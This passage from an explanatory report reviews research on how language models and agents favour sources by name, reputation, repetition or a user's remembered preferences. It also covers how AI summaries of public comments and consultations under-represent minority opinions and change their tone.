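A second test used real articles from AllSides, an American company that rates outlets' politics and publishes left, centre and right reports of the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, a model picked one of the three. Showing the outlets' names moved the bigger models much further towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices largely followed the names, and the models often picked articles from right-leaning outlets that were labelled as left-leaning or centrist ones. Smaller models from the same developers hardly reacted to the names. So a model that rarely picks conservative articles may be responding to the outlet's name more than to the argument, and a test that shows articles only under their real names can't distinguish the two.

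Telling the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about outlets made little difference, and in some cases they chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often. The same instruction also told them to look for evidence and a well-rounded view, which may have changed their choices for other reasons. But models can follow instructions about what to favour. In a shopping task from the same paper, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time, and 70% when told to buy on price. An instruction to disregard a name is harder to follow, since the name is still in the text the model reads. An operator who doesn't want names to affect the choice could remove them first, as the researchers did in one condition, though articles often mention their own publisher.

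Names are also easy to imitate. GPT-4.1 nano picked the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its usual name but in only 53% under its handle on X, so it did not reliably connect the two. Khan and colleagues warn that dishonest publishers could exploit the reverse error, in which a model connects an impostor's address with a trusted brand.

### When two sources disagree about a fact

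In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in a pair differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, so they could not both be accurate. Each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. The models could not have learned the correct answers or anything about these particular sources in training, so any consistent preference had to come from the type of source.

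A model's preference for a source is measured by how much the probability of its answer changes when the labels appear. If a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50% without labels, and 62% when the first table is labelled as coming from an agency and the second from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 12 points. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, with government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

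The models reasonably trusted a civil registry over an anonymous account on a date of birth, but their response to repetition is harder to defend. When the account's table appeared twice, they switched to the account's version, with an average shift of 30 points. When two different accounts each supplied a copy, the shift was 34 points, hardly more than when one account repeated itself. When the researchers printed the table once and credited it to both accounts, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the registry. The models were mostly reacting to repeated text, and much less to the number of sources.

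This is far from sensible weighing, as a small calculation shows. Say the agency is right 90% of the time, an account is right 60% of the time, and only two answers are possible. If the two disagree, the odds in favour of the agency are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. A second account that had checked independently and agreed with the first would lower this to 80%, and it would take six such accounts in all to make the agency more likely wrong than right. A second copy from the same account should not change the probability. Copies are common on the web because many sites reprint the same agency report or press release.

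Asking the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small Google model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%. In all of these tests, the models had to choose between tables without reasoning step by step, so an agent that reasons before it answers may do better.

Schuster and colleagues found the same gap between stated and actual preferences as in the news tests. Across 195 combinations of model and source contrast, models asked directly which source was more credible stated the same preference more strongly in 139 cases and the opposite preference in 38.

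### Texts with a named author

Naming the author of a text can also change how a model judges the argument. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 4,800 short model-written statements on 24 contested topics. Four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the other nine named a human or an AI as the source. Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named.

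Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) suggests a narrower explanation for the Taiwan case. The reason given in DeepSeek Reasoner's output was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so the model may have rated the statement lower because the opinion was unexpected from a Chinese author. Some other results fit this explanation. For example, the same model agreed slightly more with statements by Chinese authors than with unattributed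 ones on the war in Gaza. However, the drop also appears in the average over all 24 topics, most of which have no obvious Chinese position, so a mismatch between author and opinion may not fully explain it.

Loi has since tested the idea on newer models in a preregistered study. If a model marked down an organisation regardless of what it argued, every text under its name should lose about the same amount. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument on the same subject got 0.74 under CODEPINK's name and 0.72 under the College Republicans'. CODEPINK's name therefore lowered the rating only for the national-security argument, which is unexpected from an anti-war group. The design can't rule out other explanations for this result,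 such as the model treating CODEPINK as less knowledgeable about national security. GPT-4o showed no such gap above Loi's reference size of 0.05.

Models aren't always more easily swayed than people. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Participants who thought a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones 3.35 on average, while those who thought an AI had written them gave 2.53. Ratings of the sound comments barely differed. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label. But a label such as "written by a human" implies no position on the topic, so it can't produce the mismatch that Loi describes.

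### Six models and ten search results

Hagar's audit of October 2026 comes closer than any of these experiments to letting an agent search, read and cite as it would for a user. It ran three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models in an open-source agent program whose instructions, tools and memory the researcher controlled. The agents answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, including whether fraud was likely to play a role and which party would win the Senate. In a September survey that Hagar cites, 11% of registered voters said they used chatbots for election information.

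Every search on a given question returned the same ten articles in shuffled order. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist and three from right-leaning ones, by AllSides' ratings. The tenth made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. The agents could open and read any of the ten. Hagar varied only a short memory about the user, which the agent received just before the question. Hagar tested nine memories and a control without one, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 3,000 trials.

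The audit's balance score covers the first three articles cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning one scores (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −1/3. Swapping one of the left-leaning articles for a right-leaning one changes the score to (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = +1/3, a difference of 2/3. An average shift of 0.125 is therefore equivalent to one such swap in about five answers. The average can't show whether this is what happened, because other changes could produce the same shift. For example, replacing a left-leaning article with a centrist one moves the score by 1/3, and doing so in three answers out of eight would also give 0.125.

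Without any memory, all six models favored left-leaning articles, with average scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Picking at random from the ten results would average zero. A score of −0.36 means roughly one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in every three picked.

This lean describes what users would have received, but it doesn't measure source preference, because the articles differed and Hagar did not swap the source names on them. The left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better. Hagar took most of the results from pages that AI systems had already cited for these questions, but on three questions those systems had cited too few right-leaning articles, so Hagar had to look elsewhere for more. The added articles may have fit the questions less well.

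### What one remembered sentence changes

The evidence for the effects of memory is stronger, because each answer with a memory has a matching answer with the same model, question and article order but no memory. A memory that the user likes to read a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect on average.

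The table gives Hagar's results by model. The first three columns of figures are changes in percentage points, the next two are changes in the balance score, and the last is the share of answers citing the false or conspiratorial article.

| Model | Likes a left publisher | Likes a centre publisher | Likes a right publisher | Republican user | Distrusts media | False article, without and with distrust |
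|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +12 | +22 | +18 | +0.07 | +0.17 | 24% → 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +14 | +24 | +24 | +0.13 | −0.07 | 26% → 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +40 | +30 | +34 | +0.09 | +0.08 | 6% → 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +48 | +26 | +50 | +0.08 | +0.14 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +38 | +52 | +54 | +0.24 | +0.19 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +46 | +42 | +54 | +0.13 | +0.22 | 0% → 0% |

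Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles in a typical answer, so the preferred publisher was usually cited already and mostly moved up the list. GPT models cited about three, so the preferred publisher often appeared in answers that would otherwise have left it out. The share of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers that cited the right-leaning favourite among the first three sources rose from 24% to 78%.

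When the agents remembered that the user was a Republican, the balance moved right by 0.125 on average, though only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra individually showed a statistically clear shift. When they remembered that the user was a Democrat, it moved left by 0.035, which could be chance. Hagar suggests that the models already leaned left and so had less room to move further that way. If that fully explained the difference, Fable 5.1, which leaned least, should have moved most, but it shifted by only 0.03 while Sonnet 5.5 shifted by 0.14. With 50 trials per model and condition, these differences are too noisy to confirm or rule out the explanation. The user's job made no clear difference, even though American professors are mostly Democrats and estate agents lean Republican, so there is no sign that the agents guessed users' party from their job.

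The result on false claims needs the most care. When the memory described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election, citations of the false or conspiratorial article rose by 6.3 points on average. Nearly all of that comes from Opus 5.5, where the rise is too large to be chance. A second statistical method, applied to the three Claude models alone, gives a rise of 6.5 points with a range that includes zero. Almost all the extra citations came after the first three. Hagar also counted citations that criticised the claim, and an agent helping with such a theory might well cite a conspiracy article to rebut it. The test also can't separate the effect of the distrust from that of the theory, since the memory contained both.

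The GPT models avoided the false article, with or without the memory. Citing fewer articles can't fully explain their zeros, because an agent that picked three of the ten at random would still cite the false one in 30% of answers.

Hagar's memories were single sentences. Commercial products accumulate many facts about a user, so one preference among hundreds may count for less. But in a live product, a memory could also change the search query, which was not possible here because the search results were fixed.

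### Bias or evidence?

Whether any of this is a fault depends on whether a source's identity is a legitimate reason to believe a claim. Khan and colleagues decline to take a position. Loi argues that ignoring the source is a policy with its own drawbacks, not a neutral default.

The case for ignoring a source's reputation is simplest when readers can inspect the content themselves. The validity of a proof, or of the reasoning in a policy argument, doesn't depend on who wrote it. Citing only known outlets also favours established publishers, because the residents' blog never gains the readers and links it needs to become known. Where reputations are disputed along party lines, as in American news, a model that relies on them takes a side without giving any argument about the article itself.

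One reason to weigh a source's identity is that readers can check so little of a news article themselves. They can't re-interview the witnesses or measure the water on the field, so it matters who is speaking, what they are in a position to know and what they stand to gain. Loi gives the example of a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. Its reasoning may be the same as an environmental group's, but there is reason to take it more seriously because the institute has less to gain from making the argument. Models also sometimes handle expertise sensibly. With the text held constant, they picked the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers.

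Loi recommends that an agent judge the reasoning without regard to the name, let the source affect its confidence in claims it can't check, and treat doubts about who really wrote something as a separate question. In Loi's earlier, exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 mixed these questions together. An argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing scored 0.65 with no author and 0.58 when attributed to a foundation close to the Social Democrats, because the model found the view out of character. In another run, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal restraint, because the view was out of character for him and so presumably well founded. The model gave no rule for when an out-of-character view should raise a score rather than lower it.

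The weak point in this approach is its reliance on expected positions, which can come from an organisation's record or from a stereotype. "A person from China" has no such record, so any position expected of them would rest on a stereotype. Loi accepts this danger and would count only documented commitments. Institutions' reputations can also mislead. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they point out that interest groups can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account.

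Under Loi's distinction, the experiments deserve different verdicts. It is sound for an agent to believe a registry over an anonymous account, but not to change sides because the account repeated itself. Choosing the better-known outlet when two stories are otherwise equal is a reasonable tie-break for one reader, although an agent that breaks millions of ties this way sends nearly all the traffic to the same few publishers. The AllSides swaps are harder to justify, because the articles differed and the models had the full text, yet the outlet's name still largely determined the choice. Loi's own test is the clearest failure, because the models were asked how strong an argument was and had the argument in front of them.

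### Following the user's taste

Memory adds the user's source preferences to the model's own. People have always chosen their newspapers, and an agent that cites the ones a user likes arguably respects that choice. The alternative is the model's default preference, which nobody chose and which leaned left in Hagar's audit. For this reason, Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences.

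This is more likely to narrow what a user sees when an answer cites few sources. In a list of three, a favourite that appears in 78% of answers instead of 24% usually displaces another source. If the favourite moves to the top of a list of seven, the user can still click on the other six.

The effect of personalisation also depends on how balanced the default answer is. GPT-6.1 Sol's balance went from −0.36 with no memory to about −0.12 for a Republican user, so by that measure the personalised answer was more even. A Democrat who got the default answer saw a more one-sided list than the Republican did, and had no reason to suspect it.

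A stronger objection is that most of these users hadn't asked for citations tailored to them. "The user likes to read the Washington Examiner" is about sources, though somebody may enjoy a paper without wanting it as evidence on election fraud. "The user identifies as a Republican" doesn't mention sources, and the citations shifted anyway. Hagar notes that people often don't know how much these systems store about them. A newspaper reader knows which paper they are reading, but someone who mentioned their party to an agent months ago, while asking about something else, is unlikely to connect that with the links under today's answer.

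Readers' taste is also a better guide for some questions than for others. Someone asking which party's housing policy is fairer may reasonably want to start with writers who share their values. But the answer to whether the field floods is the same for every resident. If an agent gives the drainage report to the plan's supporters and the blog to its opponents, neither side sees the evidence the other is relying on.

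## Which opinions a summary leaves out

Comments on a local plan don't come from publishers, so an agent that summarises them can't judge them by a publisher's reputation. It still has to leave things out, as the forum's agent did with the five comments about the travelling fair. Whether that was a mistake depends on how far a summary should represent small groups, and people who agree on every fact about the thread can still disagree about that. The easiest thing to measure is coverage, the share of the distinct opinions in a set of texts that a summary mentions, though somebody first has to decide which opinions count as distinct.

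### How a comment gets lost

Some posts never reach the model that writes the summary. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* examined the summaries that Weibo, a large Chinese social network, attached to trending hashtags in late 2024. For 2,421 hashtags, the system used 22,172 of 644,485 posts, or about 3.4%. The researchers noticed that it favoured verified institutions and accounts with many followers, so a point made only by ordinary users was unlikely to be included.

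Even a model that receives every comment doesn't count how many people hold each opinion unless someone asks it to. It writes the summary one word at a time, and the ideas that recur in the comments influence it most. Repetition swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, and a comment thread repeats popular opinions often. A view that five people each express in different words has much less influence on the summary.

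Long comments also lose material when a system labels each one with only its main argument. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. A convenience-store worker wrote that the shop already stocked more fresh food than before, that food-stamp users were not its only customers, and that stock kept to meet a required minimum would go to waste. Asked for the main argument in a word or two, GPT-5.4 gave the burden on small stores and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave inventory waste. Both are fair readings, but a count based on either label would omit the other argument.

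Summaries also tend to lose the original tone. On a scale from about −2 to 2, the Weibo posts had an average sentiment of 0.39, the selected posts 0.45 and the summaries 1.04. About nine-tenths of the increase therefore came from the writing rather than the choice of posts, though some of it may come from the sentiment classifier, if it scores smooth prose as positive. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found something similar in 41,331 summaries of news articles, which were less partisan, angry and fearful than the articles. That may be an improvement for news, but in a thread of complaints the anger is part of what people are telling the council, and "concerns about flooding" doesn't convey it.

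Summaries may lose personal experience just as easily. *DOCKET* (2026) asked models to write comments on proposed US rules rather than summarise existing ones. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims, against 16% in real comments, and only 0.8% of the models' claims came from experience. If models do the same when summarising, they would turn "my kitchen has flooded twice" into a query about the drainage assessment.

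### Five sentences for 100 comments

A smaller thread about the same field might have 100 comments, in which 70 people oppose the homes because of traffic, 20 support them because rents are high, and 10 would accept them if the builders left room for the fair. The agent has five sentences for its summary. One standard of fairness gives each view equal space, another gives each view space in proportion to its support, and a third requires only that the summary mention every distinct view.

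| Standard | Traffic (70) | Rents (20) | Fair (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 1⅔ sentences | 1⅔ | 1⅔ |
| Proportional space | 3½ | 1 | ½ |
| Every view mentioned | at least a mention | at least a mention | at least a mention |

The equal summary makes the thread look like a three-way debate, so a newcomer would not guess that most people in it oppose the plan. The proportional summary has room for the junction, the school run and the lorries, gives rents a sentence, and ends with something like "and a few people mentioned the fair". That half-sentence names the view but leaves out that the ten people who hold it would accept the homes on a condition, which is probably the most useful thing in the thread for a council looking for a compromise. If the agent works in whole sentences, proportionality doesn't determine which view gets the last one. Traffic gets three sentences and rents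 one, and then traffic and the fair have an equal claim, of half a sentence each, to the fifth. If traffic gets it, the summary covers only two of the three views.

The third standard leaves the agent the most freedom. The agent could give each view one sentence and use the other two to explain the traffic objection, or put all three views in the first sentence and write the rest about rents. A summary that meets this standard can still badly mislead readers about how much support each view has, unless it adds numbers. "Seventy of 100 commenters oppose the plan because of traffic" conveys proportion without taking up proportional space, so mentioning every view with a count largely satisfies both camps. But doing so can make the summary long, since a thread of 600 comments may contain dozens of views as rare as the one about the fair.

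All three standards depend on how the agent divides the comments into views. If it treats the junction, the school run and the lorries as separate views, there are five views instead of three. Equal space then gives traffic three sentences out of five, almost the share it gets under proportional space, even though the comments are the same.

A proportional summary also has to specify whose opinions it represents. People choose whether to comment on a plan, so agreement among 70% of commenters doesn't show that 70% of the town agrees. A summary in strict proportion to the comments is fair to the people who commented, which may be the right aim for a newcomer's guide to the thread but the wrong one for a council that wants to know what the town thinks.

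### How well 18 models represented minorities

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this on a large scale. The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise samples of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on how informative, neutral and useful for policy it was. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models against every opinion that had gone into them.

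The scoring model is only roughly accurate. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model used as a judge. Random errors have little effect on an average over a thousand opinions, but a systematic error would skew it, for instance if the scoring model undervalued unusual wording even where the summary had captured the point.

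To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariff policy and how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they counted respondents who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Second, they converted each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and picked out those most isolated from their neighbours in each group. On tariffs, they picked the most isolated tenth, 108 opinions.

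The table shows how far the minority's average score for representation fell below everyone else's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the study identified the minority | Tariffs | AI and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they differed from most | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers drew groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the gaps. But the gaps are modest. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 in the study's scores, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point and the others are a third of a point or less. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models were 0.07 apart.

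Of the respondents who either felt they were in a minority or had an unusual opinion, less than a tenth did both, so feeling outnumbered was a poor guide to having an unusual opinion. One respondent thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help brew kombucha, but neither felt they were in a minority. Respondents who did feel that way often wrote that they were unsure or that more data was needed, which plenty of others had also written.

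An isolated text is, almost by definition, unlike most of what a summary contains, so any short summary is bound to cover that group somewhat less well. For the self-identified group, the cause may be hesitancy more than rarity, since "I'm not sure" gives a summariser little to report. Average scores also don't show whether a summary left an opinion out or covered it vaguely. The study does establish that the loss is not random and that it occurred in nearly every model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

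Giving the models more opinions improved the summaries up to about 100 opinions, but hardly at all beyond that. Current models can process far more text at once than most of the tested models could use well, so they may do better on long threads. Their instructions would still need to specify which of the three standards to follow.

### Training, counting and merging

Researchers have tried to correct the imbalance during training, in the prompt, and in a separate step before the model starts writing.

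Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained three small models to prefer fairer summaries. Their measure of fairness takes each source text and estimates what share of the summary's sentences it supports. It then averages this figure within each group, such as positive and negative reviews, and compares the group's average with the average over all the texts:

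Equal Coverage = the average, over groups, of |group's average − overall average|

A score of zero is perfectly fair. Whether equal or proportional space scores better depends on how much the comments repeat one another, although the measure's name suggests equal space. Suppose that in the 100-comment thread everyone in a group makes the same points. Under proportional space, a comment about traffic supports 70% of the summary, one about rents 20% and one about the fair 10%. The average across all comments is 54%. The groups differ from it by 16, 34 and 44 points, which gives a mean score of about 31 points. Equal space would score zero. If instead every comment makes its own point and each sentence reports just one of them, the average comment in each group supports 1% of a proportional summary, so proportional space scores zero. An operator who adopts the measure therefore adopts one of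 the two standards, possibly without knowing which.

To create training examples, Li and colleagues removed a tenth of the texts on the over-represented or under-represented side, had the model summarise the rest, and picked the fairest and least fair of the resulting summaries. They then trained the model to prefer the fairest, giving extra weight to examples that offset its usual lean. On average across product reviews and two sets of tweets, the unfairness of individual summaries fell by 12% to 21%, depending on the model. Systematic favouritism across the collection fell by 62% to 73%, partly because opposite errors cancel out across a collection. That second figure may matter to a company with a million product pages, but the first matters more for the town, which has only one plan and whose residents will read one summary.

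Human judges compared 30 pairs of summaries and found the new method fairer in 18 and an ordinary form of preference training fairer in nine. The judges agreed only moderately. The new method also needs training texts that someone has already sorted into sides, and Li and colleagues tuned each model for one kind of text at a time. As an alternative, they tested a prompt that asked for fairness, which made the summaries somewhat fairer but worse written. An AI judge preferred Gemma 2's original summaries to the prompted ones by margins of 43 to 51 percentage points.

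In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried a more specific prompt, based on research showing that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about "30%". It tells the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They tested it on sets of eight reviews or 30 political tweets. One of their measures compares each side's share of the summary's sentences with its share of the source texts, and lower scores are better. Counting improved GPT-4o mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3, but made GPT-4o's slightly worse and Llama 3.1 8B's much worse, from 28.0 to 33.9. Counting helped more when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, with GPT-4o mini's score improving from 30.2 to 25.9.

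A small model that miscounts will base its summary on the wrong count, which may be what happened to Llama. This is less of a worry with a current agent, which can label each comment separately and add up the labels with a few lines of code. The wording of the prompt is a more lasting problem, because it calls for a summary that is balanced and also reflects the numbers, and those goals conflict when 75% of the tweets support one side.

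Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate deciding which opinions to include from writing the summary. For each film review, one model records whether the critic liked the plot, the script, the performances and four other aspects. A formula then finds the overall description of the film that disagrees least with the critics taken together, and a language model turns the result into prose. An AI judge scored the summaries out of ten for how well they covered the critics' opinions. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 6.9 with this method, up from 1.5 with one that merges the reviews while writing. GPT-5's coverage score barely changed, from 7.0 to 6.9, but its score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

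The method therefore mostly helps weak models, and does not obviously help minorities. If the formula simply adds up the disagreements, then for a script that 70 critics liked and 30 disliked, "good" disagrees with 30 critics and "bad" with 70, so the formula chooses "good". A formula that minimised the largest disagreement with any one critic could choose differently. The fixed list of seven aspects restricts the summary more. A similar list drawn up in advance for the forum would include traffic, flooding and rents, but opinions about the fair would have no category.

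Buying a bigger model does not reliably make summaries fairer either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tested 13 models on news from outlets with different politics and found that mid-sized versions were fairer than larger ones. Prompts that asked for fairness helped only some models. Shrinking a model is also risky. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), the team behind the counting prompt, removed up to 40% of the parameters of three open models to make them cheaper to run. Summaries generally became less fair as the team removed more parameters, even where the usual quality scores held steady, so a council that checked only those scores would miss the change.

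### Summaries in real consultations

Summaries matter more in a government consultation than on a forum, because officials may read the summary instead of the replies. Najera and colleagues used the food-stamp comments, which came from a real consultation, to test how much the choice of model matters. The models matched human labels of whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, so by the usual test an agency could pick any of them.

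The models organised the arguments very differently. Mistral Medium sorted the comments into 137 themes on average, and GPT-5.4 into 237. After the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models gave the same main theme for only 1.4% of comments, while 78% of comments got three or four different ones. Some of this disagreement is only in wording, and the measured agreement depends on how similar two labels must be to count as one. When the models had to choose from 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts, full agreement rose to 30%. Their agreement with human theme labels still ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini.

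Najera and colleagues recommend that agencies run several models and have staff read the comments on which the models disagree. This is a good use of limited reading time, but models trained on similar text may all miss the same thing, and then no disagreement would prompt staff to look. In a trial with 40 comments, a human annotator who had seen all the models' labels changed nine of their own to labels that neither the annotator nor any model had given at first. One of the nine comments came from a dietetic intern. The annotator took its point to be the health of the whole population, while the models labelled it as access to food. A single annotator can't show which reading was better, but the changes do show that the four models together didn't cover every possible reading.

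The UK's Consult has had closer checks than most such tools. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, give it an F1 score of 0.76 in the Scottish trial, a consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Officials involved in the trial told the UK government that the tool "takes away the bias" because individual analysts can no longer project their preconceptions onto the replies. The tool does make the sorting more consistent, but a model's habit affects every reply in the same direction, whereas an analyst's habit affects only that analyst's share of the replies and different analysts' habits partly offset each other.

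The government also said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response, though they would still check the themes and could search the replies. Officials will quickly spot a silly theme, but a missing one is much harder to notice without reading the replies that should have produced it.

The UK's Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, built its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The evaluation tested whether the tool was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics, such as disability. This test can detect unequal error rates but can miss omitted opinions. A tool could sort disabled and non-disabled people's replies under "station access" with equal accuracy and still leave out the only reply about assistance dogs.

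In Canada, critics have compared a government summary with what people submitted. The innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public about its next AI strategy in October 2025. The Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) counts over 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses to 26 questions. That is an average of fewer than six answers each, so different people often answered different questions. The report puts the share from IT, technology and cybersecurity at 35%. Several language models sorted the answers, and the published report includes some of their output, which human reviewers had checked.

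The summary says that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting and keeping AI talent, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that it doesn't say who or how many did. Journalists counted the responses themselves for BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* and found the public divided between AI's economic promise and its risks. Geist (2026) compared the summary with the reports of the government's expert task force. Some of the experts wanted regulation quickly and others feared that broad rules would hold back domestic firms, but the summary largely omits these disagreements. Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* adds that the summary leaves out the controversy over the consultation itself, which one group of critics boycotted.

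None of this proves that the models caused the omissions. Civil servants played down disagreement in official summaries long before they had language models, and a ministry has little reason to publicise a boycott of its own survey. But the ministry had published the full data file, which let outsiders do the count that was missing from the summary.

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. The exception is the Weibo study, which links the summaries' cheerfulness partly to the Chinese state's long campaign for "positive energy" online, so it can't show what a different system would do with Chinese posts. These studies also don't compare how well one model covers the same views in different languages or dialects. A simple test would be to write the same ten objections in standard English, in a local dialect and in the town's second language, mix each version into the same thread, and count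 how many appear in the summary.

### When leaving something out is justified

Repeated comments are the clearest case of something a summary can defensibly leave out, but the agent must still decide how to count them. Suppose 300 residents send the forum the same template letter and 100 others write their own comments. Printing the letter's argument once loses nothing. But if the agent also counts the letter as one comment, its share of the thread drops from 75% to about 1%. If the agent counts all 300 copies, it gives more weight to whoever is best at organising. It can avoid this choice by reporting "300 copies of one letter and 100 other comments".

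Abuse is harder to summarise because an insult and an argument can appear in the same sentence. "The crook on the planning committee hid the August traffic count" contains an insult that a summary can drop and a claim that it probably should keep. If the forum has already hidden the comment as a personal attack, the summary leaves out the claim along with the insult.

An agent that leaves out a claim because it is false must again judge which sources to trust. If it omits "the field floods every winter" for this reason, it has most likely trusted the council's drainage report over the blog with the photographs. It would then be discounting the objectors' evidence and also leaving out their opinion. Reporting the belief as a belief is usually safer: "Twelve residents say the field floods, and the council's report finds no serious risk." That sentence is true whoever is right about the flooding,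 and a council needs to know what residents believe even when they are mistaken. The case for omission is stronger when repeating a claim is itself harmful, as with an unsupported accusation of a crime against a named neighbour.

Attribution also has a drawback, because some people will skim the summary and remember the flooding but forget who said it. Xu (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that readers' attitudes moved towards the position a search summary took. Dropping a claim without telling readers can also influence them, and they are less likely to notice.

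### What summaries do to the discussion below them

A summary placed above a thread can affect what people write in it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no systematic rise in toxicity, but they engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

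That last effect makes early omissions more serious. If newcomers to the forum choose their topics from a summary about traffic, flooding and rents, fewer of them will bring up the fair. The fair will then be a smaller share of the thread when the agent next updates the summary, so there will be even less reason to include it.

The format of a summary also affects readers' opinions. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 144 people saw simulated discussions with either a written summary or a breakdown of how many commenters agreed and disagreed. The percentages pushed people further towards the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their minds less. Giving opinions proportional space would probably have a similar effect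 to the percentages, and giving them equal space a similar effect to the written summaries, so the choice between these standards also affects what readers end up thinking. The results also complicate the case for adding counts to a summary, at least for residents who haven't made up their minds. CHI 2026 map's review of the experiment, also titled *Narratives and Perspectives*, notes that GPT-4.5 wrote the threads, that all the participants were in the US, and that neither format significantly changed people's willingness to join in.

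Evidence from live platforms is more mixed. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimates that Google's AI Overviews increased daily comments in ordinary Reddit groups by 12%, using adult-only groups as the comparison. The increase came mainly from more people taking part. This need not contradict Heseltine and colleagues, because a summary on Google can lead people to a discussion they would not otherwise have found, while a summary at the top of a thread gives people already there a reason not to scroll. On Weibo, the cheerful summaries had no detectable effect on the mood of later posts, but users had to scroll to a folded box and click to read one in full, and many probably never did.

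The forum's owner could hide the summary from each resident until they have posted. That would protect the variety of comments, but newcomers, who need the summary most, would have to write before reading it.

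## How a system decides that a comment is a personal attack

Whether the forum's agent hides a comment depends on several people's choices, each of which can put someone at a disadvantage. Someone writes a definition of a personal attack, annotators apply it to sample comments, and developers merge the annotators' labels and use them to train a model. The model gives each new comment a score, and the operator decides the score above which the system acts and what it does then.

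### From a definition to a hidden comment

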